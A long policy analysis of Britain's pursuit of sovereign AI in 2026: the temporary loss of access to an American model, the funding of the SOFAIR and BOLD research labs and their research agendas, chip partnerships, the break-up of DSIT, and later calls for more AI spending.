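That does not refute the theory, because Washington may not have been thinking about Britain at all. City AM reported that officials wanted to force the models off the market while they assessed them, not to target Europe. No other ally got an exemption either. But the episode suggests that leverage works better in a long trade negotiation than against a security decision taken on a Friday afternoon by people who may not have considered which allies they would upset.

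Leverage also depends on having something to withhold, and Britain cannot withhold a research paper that anyone can download. It can delay an export licence for a chip design, though this would do some harm to its own companies and its relations with America.

Ministers had moved somewhat closer to supporting ownership by the summer. Kendall told Onwurah's committee on 8 July that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models as well as chips and computing power, a firmer position than Narayan had taken in March. When Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister, Narayan began attending cabinet with a focus on the ownership of British technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*.

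### A British model or easy access to foreign ones

Cosine, a London start-up that makes AI for programmers, offered the most direct alternative to leverage. It planned to train a model called Lumen Sovereign from scratch on Isambard-AI. Customers could run the model on their own machines, even ones with no connection to outside networks. BT, HSBC, Lloyds, BAE Systems and other large companies agreed to help shape it. Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, said in City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* that businesses were becoming aware of the risk of being "wholly dependent on foreign providers". This too came before the withdrawal, which made his case to customers much stronger.

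A bank running Lumen on its own servers would have had no disruption on 12 June. Such a model could be worth having for defence contractors and others that are not allowed to send sensitive data abroad, even if it is less capable than the American ones.

The claim that Lumen would match them is harder to believe. The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* pointed out that Cosine had raised only $8 million, that its partners had signed memoranda instead of contracts, and that Isambard-AI runs on American chips. Cosine aimed to deploy the model by the end of 2026. If Cosine received the Sovereign AI fund's advertised maximum of 1 million GPU hours, it would have about a third of what DeepSeek needed for the final training of its V3 model in 2024. Cosine might well build a good specialist model for old banking and defence software, which is closer to what its partners need than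 a rival to Fable 5 would be.

Oliver Ilott, DSIT's director general for emerging technology and AI, put much more weight on access. Hazell reports that Ilott wanted Britain to be the easiest country to deploy overseas models in. The economic case for this is strong. A company that used a clearly worse British model all year to guard against an 18-day interruption would probably lose more than it saved. *Who pulls the plug*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, accepted that no domestic model competed with Fable 5 and that the gap would not close quickly.

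But Ilott's policy can only remove obstacles in Britain, and the obstacle in June was in Washington. A sensible business would use the best foreign model and keep a tested substitute ready. Mary Mesaglio of the consultancy Gartner gave Computer Weekly similar advice, suggesting that organisations design their systems to work with more than one model. The substitute would not have to be British or as good as the original.

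Others wanted to share the cost with allies. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) favoured a coalition of countries over "hopeless attempts at autarky". Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Nolan that Europe should form alliances and build smaller, more efficient models. She doubted an all-out race was worth the cost if it closed a gap of only a few percentage points.

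### Four kinds of dependence

Britain depends on foreign countries for ideas about how to build AI, finished models, chips and computing power, and permission to keep using what it buys. People who argue about sovereign AI often treat these as one problem, but the June order affected them very differently, and so would a successful research lab. The times below are rough estimates, counted from the lab's opening.

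| Dependence | What happened in June | When the lab might help |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Published methods stayed public | From two or three years |
| Models | Britain had no equal substitute for Fable 5 | Small models in two or three years, a frontier model only with much more money |
| Chips and computing | Machines in Britain kept running | Perhaps five years or more, by reducing the number of chips needed |
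| Continued access | Users lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks | Not soon, and perhaps never |

Basic research has its most direct effect on ideas. Frontier developers keep more of their methods secret than they used to, so a country without its own researchers may not understand how the best systems work, let alone improve on them. The lab could reduce the UK's dependence on these developers by finding new methods and by training people who can reconstruct what companies do not publish. The time an idea takes to reach a product varies widely. Direct preference optimisation was used in Llama 3 about a year after it was published, while ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and the lab would first need time to develop such an idea.

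Turning better ideas into British models requires someone to pay for a large training run, collect the data and maintain the result. The lab could train and release small models itself, and SOFAIR, one of the two labs chosen later in June, planned open-source ones. A model near the frontier would more plausibly come from a British company or a group of governments building a new design at scale. Narayan told MPs in March that new model architectures were among the Sovereign AI Unit's first four priorities. The unit could therefore invest in a company that grew out of the lab's work, although EPSRC had set up no formal link between the unit and the lab.

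Computing power is a harder problem. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies run most of the rest through their own control software. Amro Awad, one of the Oxford researchers, warned that servers in British data centres could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access.

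A research lab might reduce how much computing a useful model needs, though it cannot change who owns a data centre. If a new design needed a tenth of the chips, Britain's 0.1% could do the work that 1% does now. Everyone else could use the design too, so Britain would not catch up with America, but it could run more of its hospitals and ministries on machines it controls, which matters more in an emergency. The lab would depend on foreign chips throughout. An American export ban would probably leave the chips in Isambard-AI working, but make it hard to replace them or add more.

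In June people noticed that Britain depended on continued access to foreign models, the kind of dependence that research does least to reduce. Suppose the government had opened the lab in 2020 and it had made a major discovery. By June 2026 American companies would probably have been using that discovery, perhaps in Fable 5. The Commerce Department would still have sent its letter, and British users would still have lost the model, even if it was built partly on British research. They would have been better off only if someone had also used the discovery to build a model that organisations in Britain could run themselves.

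The lab might still help indirectly if it made Britain so important to AI research that Washington hesitated to cut off its access to American models. But the country's existing strengths counted for little in June, when American officials were worried about security, and a university lab would take many years to become as important as Arm.

### Open publication and foreign buyers

The main objection to the lab as a sovereignty measure is that Britain would pay for the research and other countries would benefit. Because the lab would publish openly, a company with more money and chips could exploit a discovery first. Even if a British start-up exploited it first, a foreign company could buy the start-up.

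DeepMind, the obvious example, was a London company doing the kind of ambitious, long-term research EPSRC wanted. Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, ten times the lab's grant. Narayan still counts the DeepMind researchers working on Google's Gemini models in King's Cross among Britain's strengths. They are a strength in that their skills and salaries are in London, but Gemini belongs to an American company, and Washington could restrict it just as it restricted Fable 5. Onwurah told the Commons that losing DeepMind was one of the things Britain should regret most.

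Ministers have accepted much of this criticism. Kendall wrote in the hardware plan that British breakthroughs are too often "commercialised elsewhere". They also have a safeguard that did not exist in 2014, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which Narayan cited to MPs. But investors will pay less for a start-up if they think the government may use the Act to stop them selling it.

Supporters of public research can reply that it leaves the country with trained people even when papers are used elsewhere and companies are sold. David Silver, who left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, is a recent example. At London Tech Week, Kendall gave the older example of Inmos, a chip start-up in which a Labour government invested £50 million in the 1970s. She credited its former staff with helping to build Arm, and its presence in Bristol with leading to Graphcore, a maker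 of AI chips.

Her example also supports the objection. Inmos ended up under foreign ownership, and the Japanese company SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and Graphcore in 2024. Britain kept the engineers and much of the industry but not the ownership. Someone who thinks of sovereignty as leverage may call that a success, since Arm is still based in Cambridge and the world still needs its designs, but anyone who wants British-owned technology will count all three sales as losses.

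The lab would also supply few people, and slowly. Its ten or so doctoral students would not start finishing until around 2030. Experienced researchers could help sooner by advising the government or starting companies, unless frontier developers hired them first.

A weaker reply is that the team that made a discovery and the companies close to it should have a head start, because a paper leaves out a good deal, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run stable. In AI that head start can be short. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without publishing the method. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, the following January. OpenAI is one of the world's richest AI companies and kept its method secret, yet its lead lasted about four months, so a university lab that publishes its code should not expect much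 longer. Four months could still be enough for a start-up to raise money and hire a team.

Open models are the best reply, because publishing them is an advantage. Once an organisation has downloaded a model's weights and has machines to run them on, no foreign government can switch the model off by writing to its developer. In June, more than 80 cybersecurity leaders wrote to the US government that China's Kimi K2.7 remained freely available while Fable 5 did not. Anthropic found in its own tests that Kimi could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was not uniquely dangerous, but British security teams did have a substitute for that task.

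Kimi also shows that an open model does not have to be British to keep working. The argument for a British one is that a bank or ministry may be unwilling to run a Chinese model whose training data it cannot inspect, and that a developer that has published one version can keep the next one private. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting acknowledged in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* that open models and flexible systems could give a business "operational sovereignty", but thought a strategic dependence would remain as long as foreign companies controlled the most capable models.

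A lab that released good open models every year or two would therefore give Britain some protection against another loss like June's, though every other country would have the models too. Sharing them would take little away from that protection, because a French hospital using a British model does not make it less available to a British one, and allies who use it have a reason to help maintain it. Chatham House cites gov.uk, the government's website, as a modest precedent, since many friendly countries have copied and adapted its code. The Oxford researchers want to go much further and have Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea develop advanced models together, as European countries did with particle physics at CERN and aircraft at Airbus. A basic research lab could contribute people and designs to such a project, but the partners would still have to buy the chips.

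## June 2026: one lab becomes two

On 23 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still unavailable in Britain, the government announced that it would fund two university labs instead of one. University College London (UCL) would lead the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), working with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. Oxford would lead the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), working with UCL and Imperial College London. The government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* put their combined funding at up to £60 million over six years.

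### Less money for each lab

The number of labs doubled but total funding rose by only half, so each lab can expect about £30 million, a quarter less than EPSRC had offered a single winner.

| | March, one lab | June, each lab | June, both labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total from EPSRC | £40m | about £30m | up to £60m |
| First instalment | £7.9m | about £8m | about £16m |
| Released only after the review | £32m | about £22m | about £44m |
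| Doctoral students | at least 10 | at least 10 | at least 20 |
| GPU hours, first 18 months | 3m | 3m for BOLD | 6m if SOFAIR received the same |

UKRI said it would give each lab around £8 million at first and release the rest after an assessment in the autumn. The first instalment is almost the same as in March, so the cut falls on the later money. Under the original plan, research funding for a lab that passed the review would have risen from £4 million a year to £6.4 million. With £22 million over the same five years, a lab would get £4.4 million a year, enough to continue at roughly its opening size.

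About 73% of the new total depended on the review, compared with 80% in March. If EPSRC still pays 80% of research costs, the universities will have to contribute about £7 million for each lab, or £14 million altogether, up from £9.5 million for the single lab.

It is harder to tell whether the computing time doubled too. In June, as in March, the government said only that the computing power it promised was worth tens of millions of pounds. But the University of Oxford, advertising for researchers, said that BOLD had 3 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI for its first 18 months. EPSRC had offered the same amount to the single lab, so BOLD is not splitting the original allowance with SOFAIR. If SOFAIR received as much as BOLD, the total has doubled, but the June announcements gave no figure for SOFAIR.

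UKRI said the expansion reflected "the significant opportunity identified through this programme", which does not explain why it chose two labs or £60 million. Most likely, the panel liked two proposals that would have been awkward to merge. SOFAIR mainly aims to change how a model is built, and BOLD how it learns.

### SOFAIR and new architectures

David Barber, who leads SOFAIR, argues that many current AI systems still give inaccurate answers and that they often share similar architectures, the arrangements of calculations that turn a model's input into its output. He wants to design new ones using ideas from mathematics, statistics and neuroscience, and to release the resulting models as open source.

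The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* gives the fullest account of the programme. It lists weak reasoning, poor awareness of uncertainty and a lack of explainability as the problems SOFAIR will address. The lab is developing its own multimodal foundation model, a general-purpose system that handles more than one type of data, such as text and images, to test its ideas. Oxford calls this a "frontier" model, though an allowance like BOLD's would only be enough for a good test model.

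SOFAIR also takes inspiration from how the brain combines different kinds of thinking. Barber had already worked on one version of this idea in 2017, when he, Thomas Anthony and Zheng Tian published a method called expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. A neural network quickly suggested promising moves, and a slower search program used those suggestions to explore possible continuations and pick a better move. The researchers then trained the network to imitate the search program's choices, so the next search began with better suggestions, and they repeated the cycle.

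The system learned without any human games and beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program. Later that year, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which it had independently built on much the same scheme and trained with far more computing power. A small university group can reach an important idea, but a rich company may reach it at the same time.

Yarin Gal, another SOFAIR researcher, works on measuring uncertainty. In 2016 he and Zoubin Ghahramani showed how to estimate a network's uncertainty by running the same input several times with random parts of the network switched off. Widely scattered answers indicate high uncertainty. Gal also helped develop the Oxford method of detecting hallucinations by asking a model the same question repeatedly. Both methods multiply the computation needed for an answer. An architecture that produced a reliable estimate in a single run would suit SOFAIR's other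 aim of building models that run on widely available hardware.

The main obstacle to that aim is memory. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 3.5 gigabytes at four bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and would need about 335 gigabytes even at four bits. Companies already make small models for laptops and phones, so SOFAIR would have to get more capability from each parameter to offer something new.

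A hospital could run a SOFAIR model on its own ordinary hardware and stop depending on a cloud provider, but the lab still needed a supercomputer to train the next version.

### BOLD and open-ended learning

Jakob Foerster, an associate professor of engineering science at Oxford, leads BOLD. Its name refers to open-ended learning, in which a system keeps producing or meeting new challenges instead of learning from a fixed collection of examples. Tim Rocktäschel, who leads UCL's part of the lab with Laura Toni, co-wrote *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper that contrasts this kind of learning with training language models on large, static datasets.

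The paper defines open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs or game strategies. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

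The first condition means that an observer who stops watching will find later items ever harder to predict. A machine that repeats the same ten chess openings fails this condition. The second means that watching for longer makes later items easier to predict. Television static fails it, because an hour of watching gives no clue to the next pattern.

Foerster and Rocktäschel worked on a practical version in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), written with Minqi Jiang and others. A program generates random mazes for an AI agent and estimates the agent's regret on each:

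regret = best possible score − agent's score

Regret is low for easy mazes, because the agent already does well, and zero for impossible ones, because no agent could score anything. The program saves the mazes with high regret and gives them to the agent again, so the training gets harder as the agent improves. The researchers found that the agent coped better with unfamiliar mazes when it learned only from the saved mazes and not from fresh random ones, even though this gave it less data. The method is not fully open-ended, since a maze generator can only make mazes and the agent eventually runs out of new things to learn.

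BOLD has three research programmes, which the University of Oxford described at the time of the award. "Beyond backpropagation" is a search for new ways to train neural networks. In backpropagation, the standard method, the computer runs an example through the network, measures the error and works backwards to calculate how each weight contributed to that error. It has to keep many intermediate results in memory until it has finished.

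Evolution strategies avoid the backward step. The computer makes many copies of a network, changes each one's weights slightly at random and scores the results. It then updates the original:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random change)

Changes that led to good scores count for more in the average. For large models, the random numbers alone are hard to handle, since a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs 16.8 million for every copy. In 2025 Foerster and colleagues published EGGROLL, a method that builds each change by multiplying two strips of 4,096 numbers, so it needs only 8,192. This restricts each change, but the average over many copies can still alter the layer in complicated ways. The method was competitive with a standard technique for improving language models' reasoning. It may need hundreds of thousands of copies, though, so saving memory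 does not always reduce computation.

The second programme covers AI that works with people, including "co-scientists" that help researchers generate and test ideas. Foerster's earlier work on cooperation shows why this is difficult. Suppose two players must each choose one of ten levers without talking. They earn £1 each if they match on any of the first nine, and 90p each if they both choose the tenth. An agent trained with a copy of itself settles on an arbitrary £1 lever. It then earns nothing with a stranger who has chosen a different lever, as strangers usually will.

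In 2020 Foerster and colleagues at Facebook proposed shuffling the labels of the interchangeable levers during training. This stops the agent from forming an arbitrary habit, so it learns to choose the 90p lever, the only one a stranger could also pick out. An AI assistant needs something similar if it is to work with a person who has never seen its habits.

The third programme is about robots that learn with little data and limited onboard computing power. Antoine Cully, who leads Imperial's part of BOLD, was first author of *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015). The researchers used a simulation to build a library of thousands of ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried a few promising gaits from the library, used each result to update its predictions for the others, and soon found one that worked. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning via Quality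 Diversity, Open-Ended and AI-Generating Algorithms* (Clune, 2023) reports that such methods let damaged robots adapt within one or two minutes.

Together, the labs cover the flaws ministers named in March reasonably well. SOFAIR is working on false answers and reasoning. BOLD's interest in systems that adapt after training is closer to the problem of memory, although none of its three programmes is specifically about memory. Companies are also working in both labs' fields. Rocktäschel's paper came from Google DeepMind, and David Silver's start-up is pursuing systems that learn from experience. EPSRC seems to have applied its rule against copying commercial labs sensibly, by backing work outside those companies' main business instead of looking for topics no company had touched.

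### Officials adopt the language of sovereignty

In March journalists, but not officials, had described the lab as sovereign AI. By June the people running the scheme were using similar language. UKRI said the investment would reduce dependence on "large technology providers and remote data-centre infrastructure". Barber said SOFAIR's open models would boost "UK sovereignty" by reducing reliance on a small number of model providers. Foerster wanted to help secure the country's "sovereign capability in AI". The government said the work would also help strengthen national security.

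None of these statements mentioned Anthropic. The loss of Fable 5 eleven days earlier must have made sovereign AI an attractive theme, but Kendall had been promoting it since April, and reducing dependence on a few companies was already part of SOFAIR's purpose. *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research*, published by SES, a consortium of universities in southern England, also described reducing that dependence as one of the lab's research aims.

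Barber's claim is the easiest to test, by counting the organisations that switch from an outside provider's model to one of SOFAIR's. UKRI's promise about data centres is more ambitious, because it requires useful models that are cheap to run and perhaps to train. Foerster's "capability" could mean little more than having people in Britain who know how to build advanced AI, which the labs can provide much sooner.

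Narayan also changed his pitch, from breakthroughs and British values in March to AI that would be "cheaper, more practical and easier to adopt" in June. The new pitch is a better answer for a business wondering what it will get for £60 million, but it is a risky promise to attach to blue-sky research, because either lab could make an important discovery in six years without making AI cheaper.

Foerster gave the clearest argument for how a small lab could matter. He said Britain could not win the AI race simply by outspending the largest technology companies on data and computing, so BOLD would look for fundamentally different ways to build AI. His point about spending is hard to dispute, since each lab can expect about £5 million a year and OpenAI spent nearly 3,000 times that on research and development in 2025.

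Foerster's field, reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, offers some support for the second part. Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Deep RL and the future of AI*, reported that new software had made many reinforcement learning tasks orders of magnitude faster, letting researchers in the field take on questions that had been impractical. An advance like that lets a university group run more experiments for the same money.

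It may not help the group catch up with a company that can run the same software on a hundred thousand chips. Foerster's route works best if the new method needs little computing power and gains little from more. If the method keeps improving with scale, as the transformer did, the largest companies will benefit most once they adopt it. BOLD says it wants to develop "scalable" technologies, so a success could well put Britain back in a spending race.

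BOLD's plans show how much computing a search for efficient methods can take. It hopes to gather the equivalent of 5,000 H100 chips from government and industry, about 22 times its public allowance and nearly as many as Isambard-AI has. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about £66 million a year, more than the government has offered both labs for six years.

### Reactions to the two labs

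The June coverage was friendlier than the March coverage and focused less on sovereignty. Young (2026), in *Oxford and UCL to lead £60m drive to make AI cheaper*, told business readers about AI that more companies and public services could afford to run. UKTN (2026) and Research Live's *UK funds two AI research labs* followed the government's announcement closely. Computer Weekly's *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* came closest to an independent judgement. It introduced the scheme as a recognition that Britain could not compete by putting vast amounts of money and computing power into AI. It quoted only Narayan, EPSRC's executive chair Charlotte Deane and the two directors.

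The universities were naturally pleased. Barber called SOFAIR "the missing piece in the UK AI ecosystem". Mirella Lapata, a professor of natural language processing, told the University of Edinburgh that the lab was a chance to rethink AI from first principles and build open technology for researchers and society. At Imperial, Cully told Ntumba the lab would benefit robotics, engineering and healthcare.

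Hardly anyone publicly questioned the decision to split the money, though there is a reasonable case against it. EPSRC had wanted the lab to create a "critical mass" of researchers. Two labs also need two management teams, and UKRI had suggested in its call that a lab have a manager and separate leads for technology, finance, evaluation and equality. If these five posts cost £100,000 a year each, they would use £3 million of each lab's £30 million over six years.

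The case for splitting the money is stronger, because nobody can tell in advance which high-risk idea will work. If a £40 million lab had a 10% chance of making a major discovery, two independent labs would need only a little over 5% each to have the same chance of at least one. Cutting a lab's budget by a quarter probably does not halve its chances, especially when its first instalment stays the same. The advantage is smaller than this suggests, because the government is also spending more and the labs, which both include Oxford and UCL, are not entirely independent.

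The concentration of the money is a more serious concern. Only five universities are named as members of the two labs, and all but Edinburgh are in London, Oxford or Cambridge. Bidders were asked to show how they would work with people across all parts of the UK, a weaker requirement than sharing the grant with them.

Much of the money also builds on earlier EPSRC awards. Barber directs the Gen AI Hub, which EPSRC has funded since 2024. He told Niven in *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* that the hub's experience had greatly strengthened the SOFAIR bid and that many of the hub's members were joining the lab. This is a good reason to expect SOFAIR to start quickly, and it also shows how hard it would be for a group without an earlier award to win the next one.

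The short deadline may have helped the winners, but they might also have won with eight weeks to apply, because few other British universities have comparable records in basic AI research. Funding a few strong teams is defensible for a scheme meant to change the direction of AI. A country that wants more places that can do such research would have to fund them separately.

### BOLD's launch and recruitment

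More than 350 people attended BOLD's launch festival in Oxford, the University of Oxford reported on 2 September. BOLD's leaders are merging five research groups from the three universities into one lab, with shared infrastructure and larger teams than a single professor could support. They want to combine academic openness with the pace of a start-up.

The merger makes BOLD bigger than its grant alone could support. Oxford says it has more than 80 researchers, and £5 million a year divided among them would be about £62,000 each, less than the cost of employing a postdoctoral researcher. Most must therefore have other funding. Some of the 18 doctoral students BOLD plans to recruit in its first phase will probably have other funding too. At minimum rates, their stipends and fees would cost about £1.95 million over four years, leaving almost nothing from the £2 million training grant for travel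 or management.

BOLD also advertised for up to 12 fellows, offering full academic freedom and salaries of £65,336 to £84,663. ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), a notice from a European network of AI researchers, appealed directly to people at frontier labs who felt it was "time to aim higher". The pay is good for a British university, but OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 was worth about 13 times the top BOLD salary.

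The short contracts may put off more people than the pay does. Oxford wanted recognised authorities who could manage staff and help set the lab's scientific direction, but it offered them 12-month contracts. The lab was exploring extensions, but it could not safely promise years of employment before the review released the money. That gives a researcher considering leaving a permanent job in California a reason to wait.

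### American chip partners

BOLD's collaborators include the American chip companies Nvidia and AMD, the British AI data centre operator Nscale, and the firms Iconic and Era4. EPSRC required substantial outside support, so the plan included partnerships like these from the start.

AMD (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with Oxford on 12 August. AMD would explore providing up to £5 million of computing over 18 months, through its own machines, cloud companies, public-sector partners or donated hardware. At $2 per GPU hour, £5 million would buy about 3.3 million hours, slightly more than BOLD's public allowance for the same period. Together, AMD's computing and the public allowance would supply only about a tenth of what BOLD wants.

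The words "up to" and "would explore" leave AMD plenty of room to provide less. ITPro's *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab* reported the offer alongside AMD's announcement in June that it would invest £2 billion in Britain. The support for BOLD is large for the lab but equals only 0.25% of that sum.

AMD also talks about sovereignty. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told ITPro that the company wanted to expand access to the computing needed to "advance sovereign AI". AMD, Dell and the University of Cambridge have also launched a "UK Sovereign AI Innovation Lab" in Cambridge. An American supplier can honestly use "sovereign" to mean having the power to choose, but not to mean being free from foreign interference.

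The partnerships add little to BOLD's dependence on American hardware. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, so the lab would have relied on them even without a corporate partner. Working with AMD could reduce its reliance on Nvidia. Most AI researchers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, and moving those programs to other chips can take a lot of work. BOLD would use and help improve ROCm, AMD's open-source alternative. This fits Narayan's idea of buying from several suppliers to gain bargaining power, although Nvidia and AMD are both subject to American export rules.

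BOLD's research could eventually help British chip companies as well. Evolution strategies train a model using only forward passes, which are what inference chips are designed to run. If the method became good enough, someone could train models on inference chips, the type that the government's £150 million advance purchase is meant to encourage. That is a long way off, and AMD and Nvidia could also make chips for the method.

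The greater risk is how BOLD gets its computing power. Chips that AMD donates would stay in Britain if relations worsened, but access to a company's cloud could end after the 18 months, or sooner if the US government ordered it. Unless the UK government increases its own contribution, about 95% of the 5,000 chips BOLD hopes for would have to come from partners. A lab that designed its experiments around that much outside computing would find it hard to refuse if a partner wanted a say in what it studied next.

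## Autumn 2026: calls for more money and the pending review

About £44 million of the £60 million promised to SOFAIR and BOLD still depended on the autumn review when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. He abolished DSIT, the ministry that had announced the lab. Technology executives then asked for hundreds of times the labs' budget. The Treasury allocated several hundred million pounds more to AI, mostly for security and companies.

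### Who oversees the labs now

The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, explained how other departments would divide up DSIT's work. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute. The business ministry became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), with a remit "from foundational research to starting and scaling-up innovative firms".

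Ruth Anderson, a junior minister, told the Lords that UKRI would move to DBIST and keep its £9.22 billion budget, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. EPSRC, which funds the labs, is part of UKRI, so DBIST is now responsible for it. Her assurance covered UKRI's total budget, and EPSRC could cut a single programme without changing that total.

The move separates the labs' funding from AI strategy, both of which DSIT used to handle. Under EPSRC's rules from March, DSIT officials were to meet the lab's leaders at least monthly and sit on its advisory board. DBIST will probably take over those seats, but the Cabinet Office is now responsible for AI strategy.

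The Sovereign AI Unit's position is also a little confusing. Anderson said it was going to DBIST too, but in November the Cabinet Office announced the unit's investment in Fractile, a chip company based in Bristol and London (*Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026).

MPs spent the summer trying to find out where teams from the closed Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) were going. *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had written to three secretaries of state. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported a complaint from Onwurah, the committee's chair, that ministers had still not confirmed press reports about the moves. Ministers replied on 8 September. *UK govt details unfinished transfers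 after scrapping tech ministry* (MLex, 2026) reported that the government had not yet settled where a small number of policy areas and corporate functions would go, but expected to finish the transfers by the end of the month.

The committee then took evidence on the break-up from six witnesses (UK Parliament, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026). They included Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, and Alicia Greated, who runs the Campaign for Science and Engineering.

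Lord Tarassenko warned the Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", and asked for reassurance about the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit. In Computer Weekly's account, he did not mention BOLD, although he once headed the Oxford engineering department where BOLD's director works.

The labs were probably less at risk from the upheaval than the two bodies he named. EPSRC awards and manages their grants, and it moved to the new department as a working organisation. Charlotte Deane, who led EPSRC when it chose the labs, was still in charge in November. The reorganisation matters more for what happens after the review, because the labs will eventually need ministers who remember why the government wanted them.

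### The call for £20 billion

In a September column for the business technology site diginomica, Stuart Lauchlan accused ministers of re-announcing under-funded schemes. He was writing about a £100 million competition the government had launched on 31 August, in which public bodies would become early customers of British AI companies.

The competition focuses on technology that has "moved beyond early research", according to the government's *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, so it was not meant for work like the labs'. One challenge is to connect data and frontier AI across defence systems, and another is to test the security of AI agents. But the competition does address a weakness in the government's plans, because a discovery at UCL or Oxford is more likely to stay in British hands if a British company can find its first customer in the UK.

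Lauchlan's charge of re-announcement also has some merit beyond the competition. In June ministers had counted £100 million of an earlier promise towards the hardware plan, and the £40 million offered for the labs in March was probably part of the total UKRI had announced in February. But the June announcement added £20 million to the labs' offer, and EPSRC committed about £16 million of the resulting £60 million without waiting for the review.

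The largest demand came from industry. Koopman (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* on 28 September that British technology bosses wanted the government to commit more than £20 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure. Two days later, ITPro reported that they had requested, in an open letter, at least £20 billion over five years.

That is £4 billion a year, 400 times what the two labs can expect together. The full sum would pay for 26 supercomputers like the £750 million machine planned for 2030. Alternatively, at $2 per GPU hour, £4 billion a year would rent about 300,000 H100s around the clock, equivalent to 56 copies of Isambard-AI. That would still be about a sixth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

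The executives have a commercial interest, as the technology industry would build, supply and run the infrastructure, but they could still be right. Britain has sovereign control over very little of the computing power it hosts, and only large purchases could change this within a few years. But much of the £20 billion would go to American chip companies, at least at first.

BOLD wants the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, which would cost about £330 million to rent for five years, or one sixtieth of the £20 billion. With that money, BOLD would no longer have to rely on AMD and other partners for most of its computing. But the executives were asking for infrastructure, and new public machines would help the labs only if the government reserved time on them for basic research.

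Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, raised the question of scale more usefully during the Lords exchange. He said leading companies were spending about £500 billion on AI that year and that Britain's national spending would be roughly 0.3% of that, or £1.5 billion. He asked whether the government would concentrate on areas where Britain had an advantage or keep trying to lead in every area. Anderson replied that using technology to fuel economic growth was a priority, which did not answer the question.

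Dixon was talking about the whole country's spending. The labs' £10 million a year is less than 1% of his £1.5 billion, so his figures cannot show whether the labs get too much or too little. His question about focus is more relevant to the labs. If ministers decided to concentrate spending, basic AI research would be a strong candidate, because Britain has good researchers in the field and does not need £500 billion to make use of them.

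Two more complaints came in the week before the Budget. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog* that a watchdog thought the government "far too cautious" in backing start-ups. In *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*, Koopman (2026) reported that technology bosses had told the chancellor Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign companies without a comprehensive sovereign strategy. Both complaints concerned government support for the industry in general, whereas Kirsty Grainger's objection in June to rushed funding calls had cited the AI lab by name.

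### What the Treasury added in October

The chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI spending on 24 October, four days before his first Budget. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the Budget's funding for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gave the sums for the main security programmes and the Sovereign AI Fund. The Edinburgh figure below is from the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to host £18m UK Advanced Chip Design Academy*.

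| Item | New money |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100m laboratory | £165m |
| AI Security Institute | £120m |
| A centre to find cyber vulnerabilities in infrastructure and the economy | £70m |
| National Cyber Shield, including a £25m fund for British innovators | £60m |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m |
| Chip design academy in Edinburgh | £18m |

The four security programmes total £415 million, more than half of the Budget figure. The package also includes an AI centre of excellence in Manchester to develop talent and £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

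None of the six items in the table pays for research on new model architectures or ways of learning, the subjects of SOFAIR and BOLD. Some of the money will fund other research. The AI Security Institute studies what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm, and the biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats. Edinburgh, one of SOFAIR's partners, will run the chip academy, which aims to teach chip design and connect British research with manufacturing.

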